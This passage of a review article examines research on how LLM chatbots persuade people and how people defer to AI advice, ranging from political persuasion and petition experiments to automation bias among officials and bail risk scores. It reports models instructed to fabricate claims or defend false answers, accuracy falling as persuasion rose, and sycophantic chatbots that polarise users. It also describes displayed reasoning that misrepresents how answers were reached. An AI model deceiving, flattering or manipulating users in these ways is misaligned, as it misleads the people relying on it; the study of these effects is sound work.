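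In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. A lasting effect of two points could decide a close referendum if it reached everyone, but it is much smaller than the effect measured on the day of the conversation.

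### Does the amount of information cause the persuasion?

Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, may explain both sets of results. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompts that produced more checkable claims were usually more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Across all the conditions they tested, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

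The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so they can say that the information prompt caused people to change their opinions more and the chatbot to make more claims. Comparing whole groups also avoids a problem with comparing individual conversations, where an open-minded participant might ask more questions and so receive more facts. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. Instructions to use evidence might also make replies longer, clearer or more confident, and any of these could have changed people's minds.

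The comparison with experts includes a more direct test of whether information is what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI systems write about as slowly and as briefly as the debaters. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which made the AI systems only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well the system understood them and how enjoyable it was. This is what one would expect if the information caused most of the persuasion.

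However, the limit changed the number of claims, the number of words and the speed all at once. When the researchers analysed words and claims together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, but this is again a correlation. A cleaner experiment would keep replies the same length and vary only how many factual claims they contain.

The benefit of each extra claim also seems to shrink as the number of claims grows. The limited systems made about 25 fewer claims and their effect was 4.2 points smaller, a difference of 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the *Science* paper. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of models and issues, but it makes sense that later facts in a conversation would have less effect than earlier ones.

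Even if information does cause the persuasion, it could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, in which case they would be responding more to the appearance of evidence than to the evidence.

This makes it hard to separate persuasion from deference. Suppose a participant opposes a new railway, reads 25 facts about it in nine minutes and changes her mind. She has considered reasons, so she has not simply adopted the chatbot's conclusion. But she cannot have checked most of the facts, so she accepted them because the chatbot stated them, and her conclusion depends on their accuracy.

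### Persuasion and accuracy

The *Science* paper is unusual in checking facts on a large scale. The researchers had an LLM with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and professional fact-checkers rated a sample to validate the method. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84. The LLM rated 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Accuracy was lower in many of the conditions where persuasion was higher:

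| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Further training of open models on persuasive conversations | +0.26, not distinguishable from zero | +4.9 |

The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight, but it also reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Opinions would shift by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the conditions they tested.

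The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than it did with the ordinary information prompt, but it was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model that has to produce 25 facts runs out of reliable ones and includes doubtful ones.

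If so, persuasion and accuracy need not conflict. The further training in the table made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and a developer could reward a model for accuracy as well as for changing minds. In the comparison with experts, some AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

The public may not create much pressure for accuracy, because participants rarely noticed inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the chatbot had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims made them feel they had learned something just as accurate ones did. People's impressions are therefore a poor check on what a chatbot tells them. This does not prove that participants were careless, because many of the errors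 may have been impossible to detect without looking them up.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

An opinion about a candidate may be harder to change than an opinion about a policy, because people often have long-standing party loyalties. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, put the average effect at 2–3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

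The chatbots had more effect on voters who opposed their candidate than on those who already supported them. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward her. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* puts the pro-Trump chatbot's effect on Harris supporters at more than two points, but the website The Doctor Will See You Now puts it at 1.51.

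The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' national elections in 2025, and Smithsonian Magazine reports an average shift of about ten points. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was also at least ten points. The effect may have been smaller for Trump and Harris because Americans had already heard so much about them that a chatbot could tell them little new. Research on human campaigning supports this, since voters respond more to information about candidates they know less about.

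Commentators often compare these results with political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But these results are measured in points on a rating scale, so a four-point shift does not mean that four in every hundred people changed their vote. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

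As in the UK study, facts helped to persuade people. Conversations about policy changed people's preferences more than conversations about personality did, and of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers examined, supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. Most claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates. This difference appeared across countries and models, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. If a model has learned fewer accurate arguments for one side, asking it for more arguments will produce more errors on that side.

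### From opinions to actions

People can change their opinions without acting on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to a chatbot about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

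The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight strategies tested in the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed people's opinions most but was the least effective at getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the chatbot combine all the other methods raised signing by 23.7 points.

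The researchers found no significant correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A more informative result is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. Many supporters only needed to be asked. A chatbot could therefore affect politics by mobilising people without changing their opinions, and studies that measure only opinion would miss this.

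In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition and giving away a small bonus are small commitments, so these results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to join a party or change their vote.

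### Influence without an open attempt to persuade

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI system to persuade people. A campaign might do the same, but most people who discuss politics with a chatbot are using a general-purpose product with no such instructions. It could still influence them through the words it suggests, the facts it selects or how readily it agrees with them.

Writing assistants can influence their users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set to suggest ways of continuing their sentences that favoured one side. These participants' posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. One explanation is that people take the words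 they have accepted as evidence of what they think.

This does not happen with every kind of assistance. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested messages to people having divisive political conversations. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but nobody's position on the policy changed. The suggestions were designed to improve the conversation and did not favour either side.

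Slanted answers can also shift people's political views. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with LLMs that had no instructions to persuade them. Afterwards, the Democratic candidate's lead among participants had grown from 0.7% to 4.6%. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues gave people political tasks and let them consult a model with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. Participants tended to move toward the model's bias, even if they belonged to the opposite party.

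People may be less guarded when they do not expect a chatbot to try to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI system would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a slant that nobody notices would not trigger the same suspicion. But a chatbot with a mild slant makes a weaker case than one that argues as hard as it can, so it is not obvious which would have more influence.

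Sycophantic chatbots tell users what they want to hear, giving a supporter of rent control reasons to support it and an opponent reasons to oppose it. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found that brief conversations with such chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and regarded them as unbiased. The effect on opinion came largely from a one-sided selection of facts, a mechanism similar to the one in the persuasion experiments.

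The usual measure of persuasion, the average change in opinion, can miss that a chatbot has made people's views more extreme. Suppose half of the participants rate rent control at 70 and the other half at 30. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, the first half rate it at 75 and the second at 25. The average is 50 both times, so the measured shift is zero, but the two groups are now ten points further apart. Researchers can detect the change only by measuring how far each person moves from the middle, or how sure people are.

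### Reducing false beliefs and increasing knowledge

Persuading people with facts can also correct their mistakes. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An LLM then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts would do little to change them.

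Chatbots can also improve political knowledge, as Luettgau and colleagues (2026) report in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. This means that people who would otherwise have searched the web learn as much from a chatbot as they would have from searching, and the benefit is larger for people who would otherwise have looked nothing up.

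A 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues reports that LLMs can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Most people cannot tell from the conversation alone whether a chatbot's claims are true. Whether chatbots make the public better informed will also depend on which sources they replace. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a chatbot that is right 80% of the time might inform people better than a campaign leaflet but worse than a good newspaper.

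### Would voters pay attention without being paid?

The main objection to the persuasion experiments is that researchers paid people to take part. A voter who receives a message from a campaign's chatbot can delete it, and most people would not choose to spend nine minutes arguing about planning law. The experiments measure how a conversation affects the people who have it, so their results may be a poor guide to the effect of inviting voters to have one.

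The number of people who will talk to a campaign's chatbot can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 voters and 1% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If those 1,000 people move by an average of ten points, the average shift among everyone contacted is only 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect remains a month later, the average shift falls to 0.04 points. An advertisement that moved each viewer by half a point would produce an average shift of 0.25 points if half of the voters saw it.

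The researchers point out that participants in the *Science* paper could stop after two rounds and still be paid, but continued for an average of seven. This suggests that people find such conversations interesting once they have started. It doesn't show that they would start one without payment, and people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually willing to answer questions. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and cite preliminary work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), which suggests that long, fact-filled conversations are the hardest to bring about in real life.

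Participants may also have only pretended to change their minds, because they could guess what the researchers wanted. The follow-up several months later is evidence against this, since they had little reason to keep pretending for so long. But the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by then, so some of the original effect could still have been politeness.

In most experiments, participants heard one side and gave their opinion straight away. During a real election campaign, they would also hear from the other candidate, journalists and their families. The effects might largely cancel out if both parties used equally persuasive chatbots. They would not if only one party could afford a good chatbot, or if the company behind the best one decided which positions it would argue for.

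The objection is weaker for chatbots that people already choose to use. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a party's tax plan is attentive without being paid, and may return many times. The experiments on slanted and sycophantic answers are closer to this situation, but they also used recruited participants and mostly tested a single session. To find out what happens outside a survey, researchers could offer a chatbot to randomly chosen voters, leave them free to ignore it, and ask everyone about their opinions months later, including those who never used it. None of the persuasion experiments described here did this.

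## Experiments on following wrong advice

Some experiments use questions with known answers and deliberately include some wrong advice. They can show how often people accept a false claim and what makes them more likely to do so. Experiments on political opinions can show that people changed their minds but seldom whether they were right to, because those opinions can't be checked against known correct answers.

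### How the experiments work

Most of these studies use the judge-advisor design, which Ibrahim and colleagues trace to earlier research on human advice. The participant, or judge, answers each question before and after seeing the advice. The researchers make some of the advice wrong, either by choosing questions the AI system got wrong or by telling it to defend a false answer.

In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered correctly 67% of the time when the system was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. The wrong advice may not have caused the whole gap, since some questions may lead both people and AI systems to the wrong answer. Without participants' answers from before they saw the advice, it is hard to tell how much harm the wrong advice did.

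### Bare answers, arguments and track records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad advisor. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much the model influenced students after that experience.

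The third experiment, with 420 students, was the most demanding. The fifth question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always defended the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a line stating that the other answer was correct. Some also learned the right answer after each question. The table shows the share who ended up choosing the wrong answer:

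| The assistant's first four answers | Conversation | One-line answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right, and students learned this | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong, and students learned this | 21% | 6% |
| All right, but students got no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong, but students got no feedback | 48% | 16% |

The one-line answer gave no reasons, so students who switched after reading it were strictly deferring to the assistant. Across all the conditions, 17% switched after the one-line answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. The assistant's arguments therefore had a larger effect than its answer without reasons, even though they supported a false conclusion.

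Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (48% versus 38%, a difference that could easily be chance). Students tended to trust the assistant from the start and to lose trust only when they saw it make mistakes. Feedback protected them from the bad assistant, but it also gave them reason to trust the good one. When that assistant later defended a false answer, two thirds of the students followed it.

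Students were easier to sway when they were unsure. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students' confidence on the fifth and last question was only about 23%, and between 88% and 90% of them adopted the assistant's answer, whatever its record. The assistant was right about half of the time on that question, so many of those students were right to switch.

Whether the assistant was right made some difference to the students. On the first question of the first two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was defending the right answer and 57% of the time if it was defending the wrong one. Companies don't normally instruct a chatbot to defend false answers as persuasively as it can, so the results are better evidence of what a deceptive system could achieve than of how often ordinary mistakes mislead people.

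### Confident wording

Jones and colleagues compared whole conversations with bare answers, so their results don't show which features of the assistant's writing were persuasive. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone separately. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, an AI system's verdict on it and an explanation of the verdict. The researchers inserted an error into most of the explanations. They used words such as "might" and "possibly" in some explanations and "definitely" and "clearly" in others.

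Confident wording lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Someone with a 50% chance of reporting an error in a neutral explanation would have a 38% chance if the explanation sounded confident. The tone made no detectable difference to how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would not have detected the effect.

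The type of error mattered more than the tone. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. An omission is hard to notice because the reader has to think of what is missing. Omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in the reasoning of real AI systems.

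Because moral verdicts are debatable, this experiment tests whether people notice flawed reasoning rather than whether they accept wrong answers. Participants may also have read more carefully than usual, since the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its users' confidence

Confident wording would do less harm if systems used it only when they were likely to be right. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can see the probability it gives each option, but users normally see only the words.

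*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities LLMs assign to their own answers with users' impressions of those answers. In two experiments using GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, 301 participants saw questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Their estimates were also worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

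The overestimate partly results from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a range of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant who had found chatbots more reliable than this in daily life would have seemed overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions does not explain why people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models contained useful information about their own reliability, but their explanations did not include it.

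The same researchers narrowed both gaps by matching the wording to the model's probability, which suggests the wording causes at least part of the problem. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

### Displayed reasoning

Many AI systems now show reasoning before they answer, often in a shortened form. The text resembles a person thinking aloud, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can mistake such text for evidence that the system understands the question. It cites earlier research which found that the displayed steps do not always match the process that produced the answer. The paper has no experiment of its own, but two other studies tested how people respond to such reasoning.

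Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. In each of 40 rounds, participants decided whether to hire a candidate, saw an LLM's recommendation, and decided again. They earned a small bonus for every correct decision. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the LLM both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality, the most important of the three. The researchers told them that the LLM did not have this rating.

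Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the system in 77.3% of their final decisions over the last 20 rounds. Agreement was 81.3% among those who saw one line of reasoning and 81.7% among those who saw three. Reasoning based on incomplete information made people follow the system more, even though they knew what information the system lacked. But the effect was only about four percentage points, and participants in every group still relied on the system less once they had the extra rating.

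That rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points among those who saw the longest reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. But they also report that it slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the system was usually sensible. The rating may therefore have helped people who saw reasoning less partly because their accuracy was already higher.

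In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw the model's full reasoning, some a summary, and some an explanation that another model had written afterwards to defend the answer.

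| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and a defence written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

The paper concludes that reasoning makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Its figures support this only for right answers, because participants accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the full reasoning. The defence written afterwards raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, a difference that could be due to chance with only 25 people in each group.

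Another result from the study gives more support to Lack and colleagues. In 83% of cases, participants said the defence helped them understand how the system had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. Yet the model that wrote the defence had not produced the answer. People seem to judge an explanation by how well it reads, which is a poor guide to how the system reached its answer.

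### Anchoring on a first answer

People also give too much weight to the first number or answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at an irrelevant number, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

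An AI system's answer is usually much more informative than the spin of a wheel, so adjusting one's judgement toward it is often reasonable. But someone who sees the answer first may look for reasons to support it instead of examining the question independently. For example, a caseworker who opens a file headed "high risk" may read an ordinary late payment as a warning sign.

The judge-advisor design makes anchoring on the system's recommendation less likely, because participants give their own answer before they see the advice. They can then anchor on that answer and rely too little on the advice. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how much people defer in an office where the recommendation is at the top of the file. Chen and colleagues' participants also decided first, so anchoring on the recommendation is unlikely to explain why displayed reasoning increased agreement.

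### Workload

Aviation researchers studied automation bias long before today's chatbots. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system that detected engine faults while they also steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel. When the automation had been consistently reliable, participants often missed its failures. They had little difficulty detecting failures when monitoring the system was their only task.

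A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered aviation, medicine and military work. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate limited attention. Someone with several demanding tasks will spend less time on the one that seems to be going well. If this explanation is right, telling people to be more vigilant would help only those with attention to spare.

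The LLM experiments described above mostly gave participants one question at a time and nothing else to do. An official with 60 cases to finish by Friday can give each one much less attention, so she could rely on an LLM more than the experiments suggest.

### The cost of checking

It can be sensible not to check a system's advice, because checking takes time. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a full check takes ten minutes. A clerk who checks everything will spend 200 minutes for each error she finds. If an error takes the office an hour to correct later, checking every case looks like a waste of time to her manager. The calculation changes if it includes the harm to the person whose benefits stop by mistake, but that harm doesn't fall on the office.

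In many experiments the system is wrong about half the time. At that rate, the clerk would find an error every 20 minutes. These studies can show what makes people accept a wrong answer, but their error rates make checking more worthwhile than it would be with a reliable system, where people hardly ever find a mistake and so have little reason to keep looking.

Access to an AI system can also make people check less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts less, and did worse, when they had access to one. Links to sources make checking easier, but few people may use them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI-written search summaries clicked through to verify it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research indicating that access to sources may help people identify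 wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when the sources give the answer little support.

The easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask whether it is sure, but this is unreliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked whether they were sure, and became less accurate on average. In the paper's own tests of 14 models, the share of challenged claims that a model abandoned ranged from 0.8% to 40%. Whether a chatbot backs down may therefore depend more on the model than on whether its answer was correct.

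### Experiments with public officials

Public officials could respond to the same advice differently from students and online workers, who usually know little about the task and have no professional reputation to protect. Officials know their own field and may have to defend their decisions.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for their 2023 article on automation bias and selective adherence. Participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts, using a prediction of each teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that the same prediction came from a human expert. They also included information that cast doubt on the prediction. If people were especially inclined to trust machines, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

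Neither the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, nor the second, with 904, found evidence of automation bias in this sense. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow the advice when it matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group, a pattern called selective adherence. This happened to a similar degree whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

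In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants also followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, and an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes had played a part. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The civil servants may have differed from the public in other ways, or been more careful not to appear prejudiced in a survey.

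By contrast, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *"Just like I thought"* that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations more when these fitted their professional intuition than when they conflicted with it. The recommendations came from a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system, which recommends where or how officers should act. Some came with an explanation, but this made no detectable difference to officers' trust.

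This policy is sensible if officers' intuitions are good, since a recommendation that contradicts an experienced officer is then more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with her. It is a bad one if the organisation bought the system to correct those intuitions. The experiment cannot show which applies, because officers would behave the same way in both cases.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied national security decisions using 9,000 adults from nine countries rather than officials. Participants identified aircraft with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and the advisor's described competence also affected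 whether people followed the advice.

If the same pattern holds among officials, a short introduction to AI could lead some of them to trust it more without helping them notice errors. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so their results do not show what training would do.

None of these three studies used a chatbot that could argue with the participant. A score beside a name resembles the one-line answer in Jones and colleagues' experiment, which changed far fewer minds than a conversation did. Findings that officials resist a score are therefore weak evidence that they would resist an LLM that can fluently answer every objection. However, officials have expertise that the students lacked, and might catch errors that the students missed.

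### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. Jones and colleagues mainly tested whether people abandon their own answer. An official could follow algorithms and experts equally, and both far too much, without showing automation bias in the first kind of study.

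Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared AI and human advisors. Participants followed the LLMs' advice 83% of the time and the human advisors' advice 65% of the time. The advisors wrote their own arguments, so the difference may reflect better arguments from the LLMs rather than a preference for advice from a machine. Together, the two studies suggest that the label "AI" matters less than the arguments an AI system can write.

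Feedback explains another part of the disagreement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it did better than a human forecaster. Many studies that find overreliance never tell participants which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues' first experiment gave feedback and used an assistant that was right half of the time. When students disagreed with the assistant, they chose its answer 77% of the time at the start and 54% by the fourth question. Losing trust was reasonable there, because the questions had two choices and the assistant was no better than guessing. It would be a mistake if the algorithm were right 90% of the time and the person 80%.

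People who find a question hard have less reason to trust their own answer, so they are more willing to take someone else's. This helps them if the system is better than they are, but it also means they defer most when they are least able to notice a mistake. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time if they said they knew how to solve the problem. Among those who said they did not, the figure was 47%, no better than guessing, though both groups were small.

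Real expertise therefore helps people resist wrong advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. A confident official may override the system because she is an expert or because she wrongly thinks she is. In either case, her overrides will look like independent judgement until someone compares them with the right answers.

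Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Laboratory participants rarely have to account for anything. In an office, the effect depends on what supervisors ask about. If they demand a written reason for every override but none for following the system, deferring becomes safer for the official. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to motivational and organisational causes of automation bias as well as the design of the system.

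### Prejudice without a change of mind

Selective adherence can produce unfair decisions even when the system is fair and the official never changes her opinion. Suppose an official reviews 100 benefit claims from each of two groups, and the system recommends investigating 20 in each. Half of the flagged claims in each group are fraudulent. The official believes the first group cheats more, so she follows all 20 recommendations against it but only ten against the second group, and she is no better than chance at picking out the fraudulent ones.

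She has followed 190 of the system's 200 recommendations, an agreement rate of 95%. The system recommended every investigation she opened, so none looks like a personal decision. But the first group faces twice as many investigations as the second. Her office finds ten cases of fraud in the first group and five in the second, although the real numbers among the flagged claims were equal. She can now point to official figures that support what she already believed. If the office uses those figures to train its next system, that system may learn her prejudice.

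An experiment that tested for changes in her beliefs would find none, and a measure of overreliance would mostly show that she rejected some recommendations. The pattern appears only if someone compares how she treats the same recommendation for different groups. An auditor would also need to examine the recommendations she ignored, because the ones she followed look proper.

The system could still be an improvement. If, without it, the official would have opened 30 investigations into the first group and ten into the second, the system has reduced the imbalance by limiting which claims she can easily justify investigating. Selten and his colleagues identify the same trade-off in policing, where officers' discretion can correct faulty recommendations but also limits how far a fair system can correct officers' biases.

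## Trials of algorithms and chatbots in courts

Like other officials, judges know their field and often work under time pressure, but a higher court can overturn their decisions. Researchers have studied risk assessment instruments, which many American courts have used for years, and, more recently, LLMs.

### A randomised trial of bail scores

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail, which the person must pay to go free. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

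Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested whether this tool changed a judge's decisions, and published their first results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). To their knowledge, it was the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in criminal courts, although researchers in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in even-numbered cases and decided the odd-numbered ones without them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. Their counts give these percentages:

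| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

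*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, makes this influence look much larger by reporting that judges in the treatment group followed the recommendations 70% of the time. In the original counts, 70% is how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen. When shown the recommendations, the judge switched to the tool's answer in a net of about one in five of the 30% of cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

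The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, but the judge set it in about 25%, with or without the recommendation. The tool slightly changed which people had to pay bail but hardly changed how many did.

### Whether the score improved the judge's decisions

It is hard to know whether those changes were improvements, because nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see, a difficulty statisticians call the selective labels problem.

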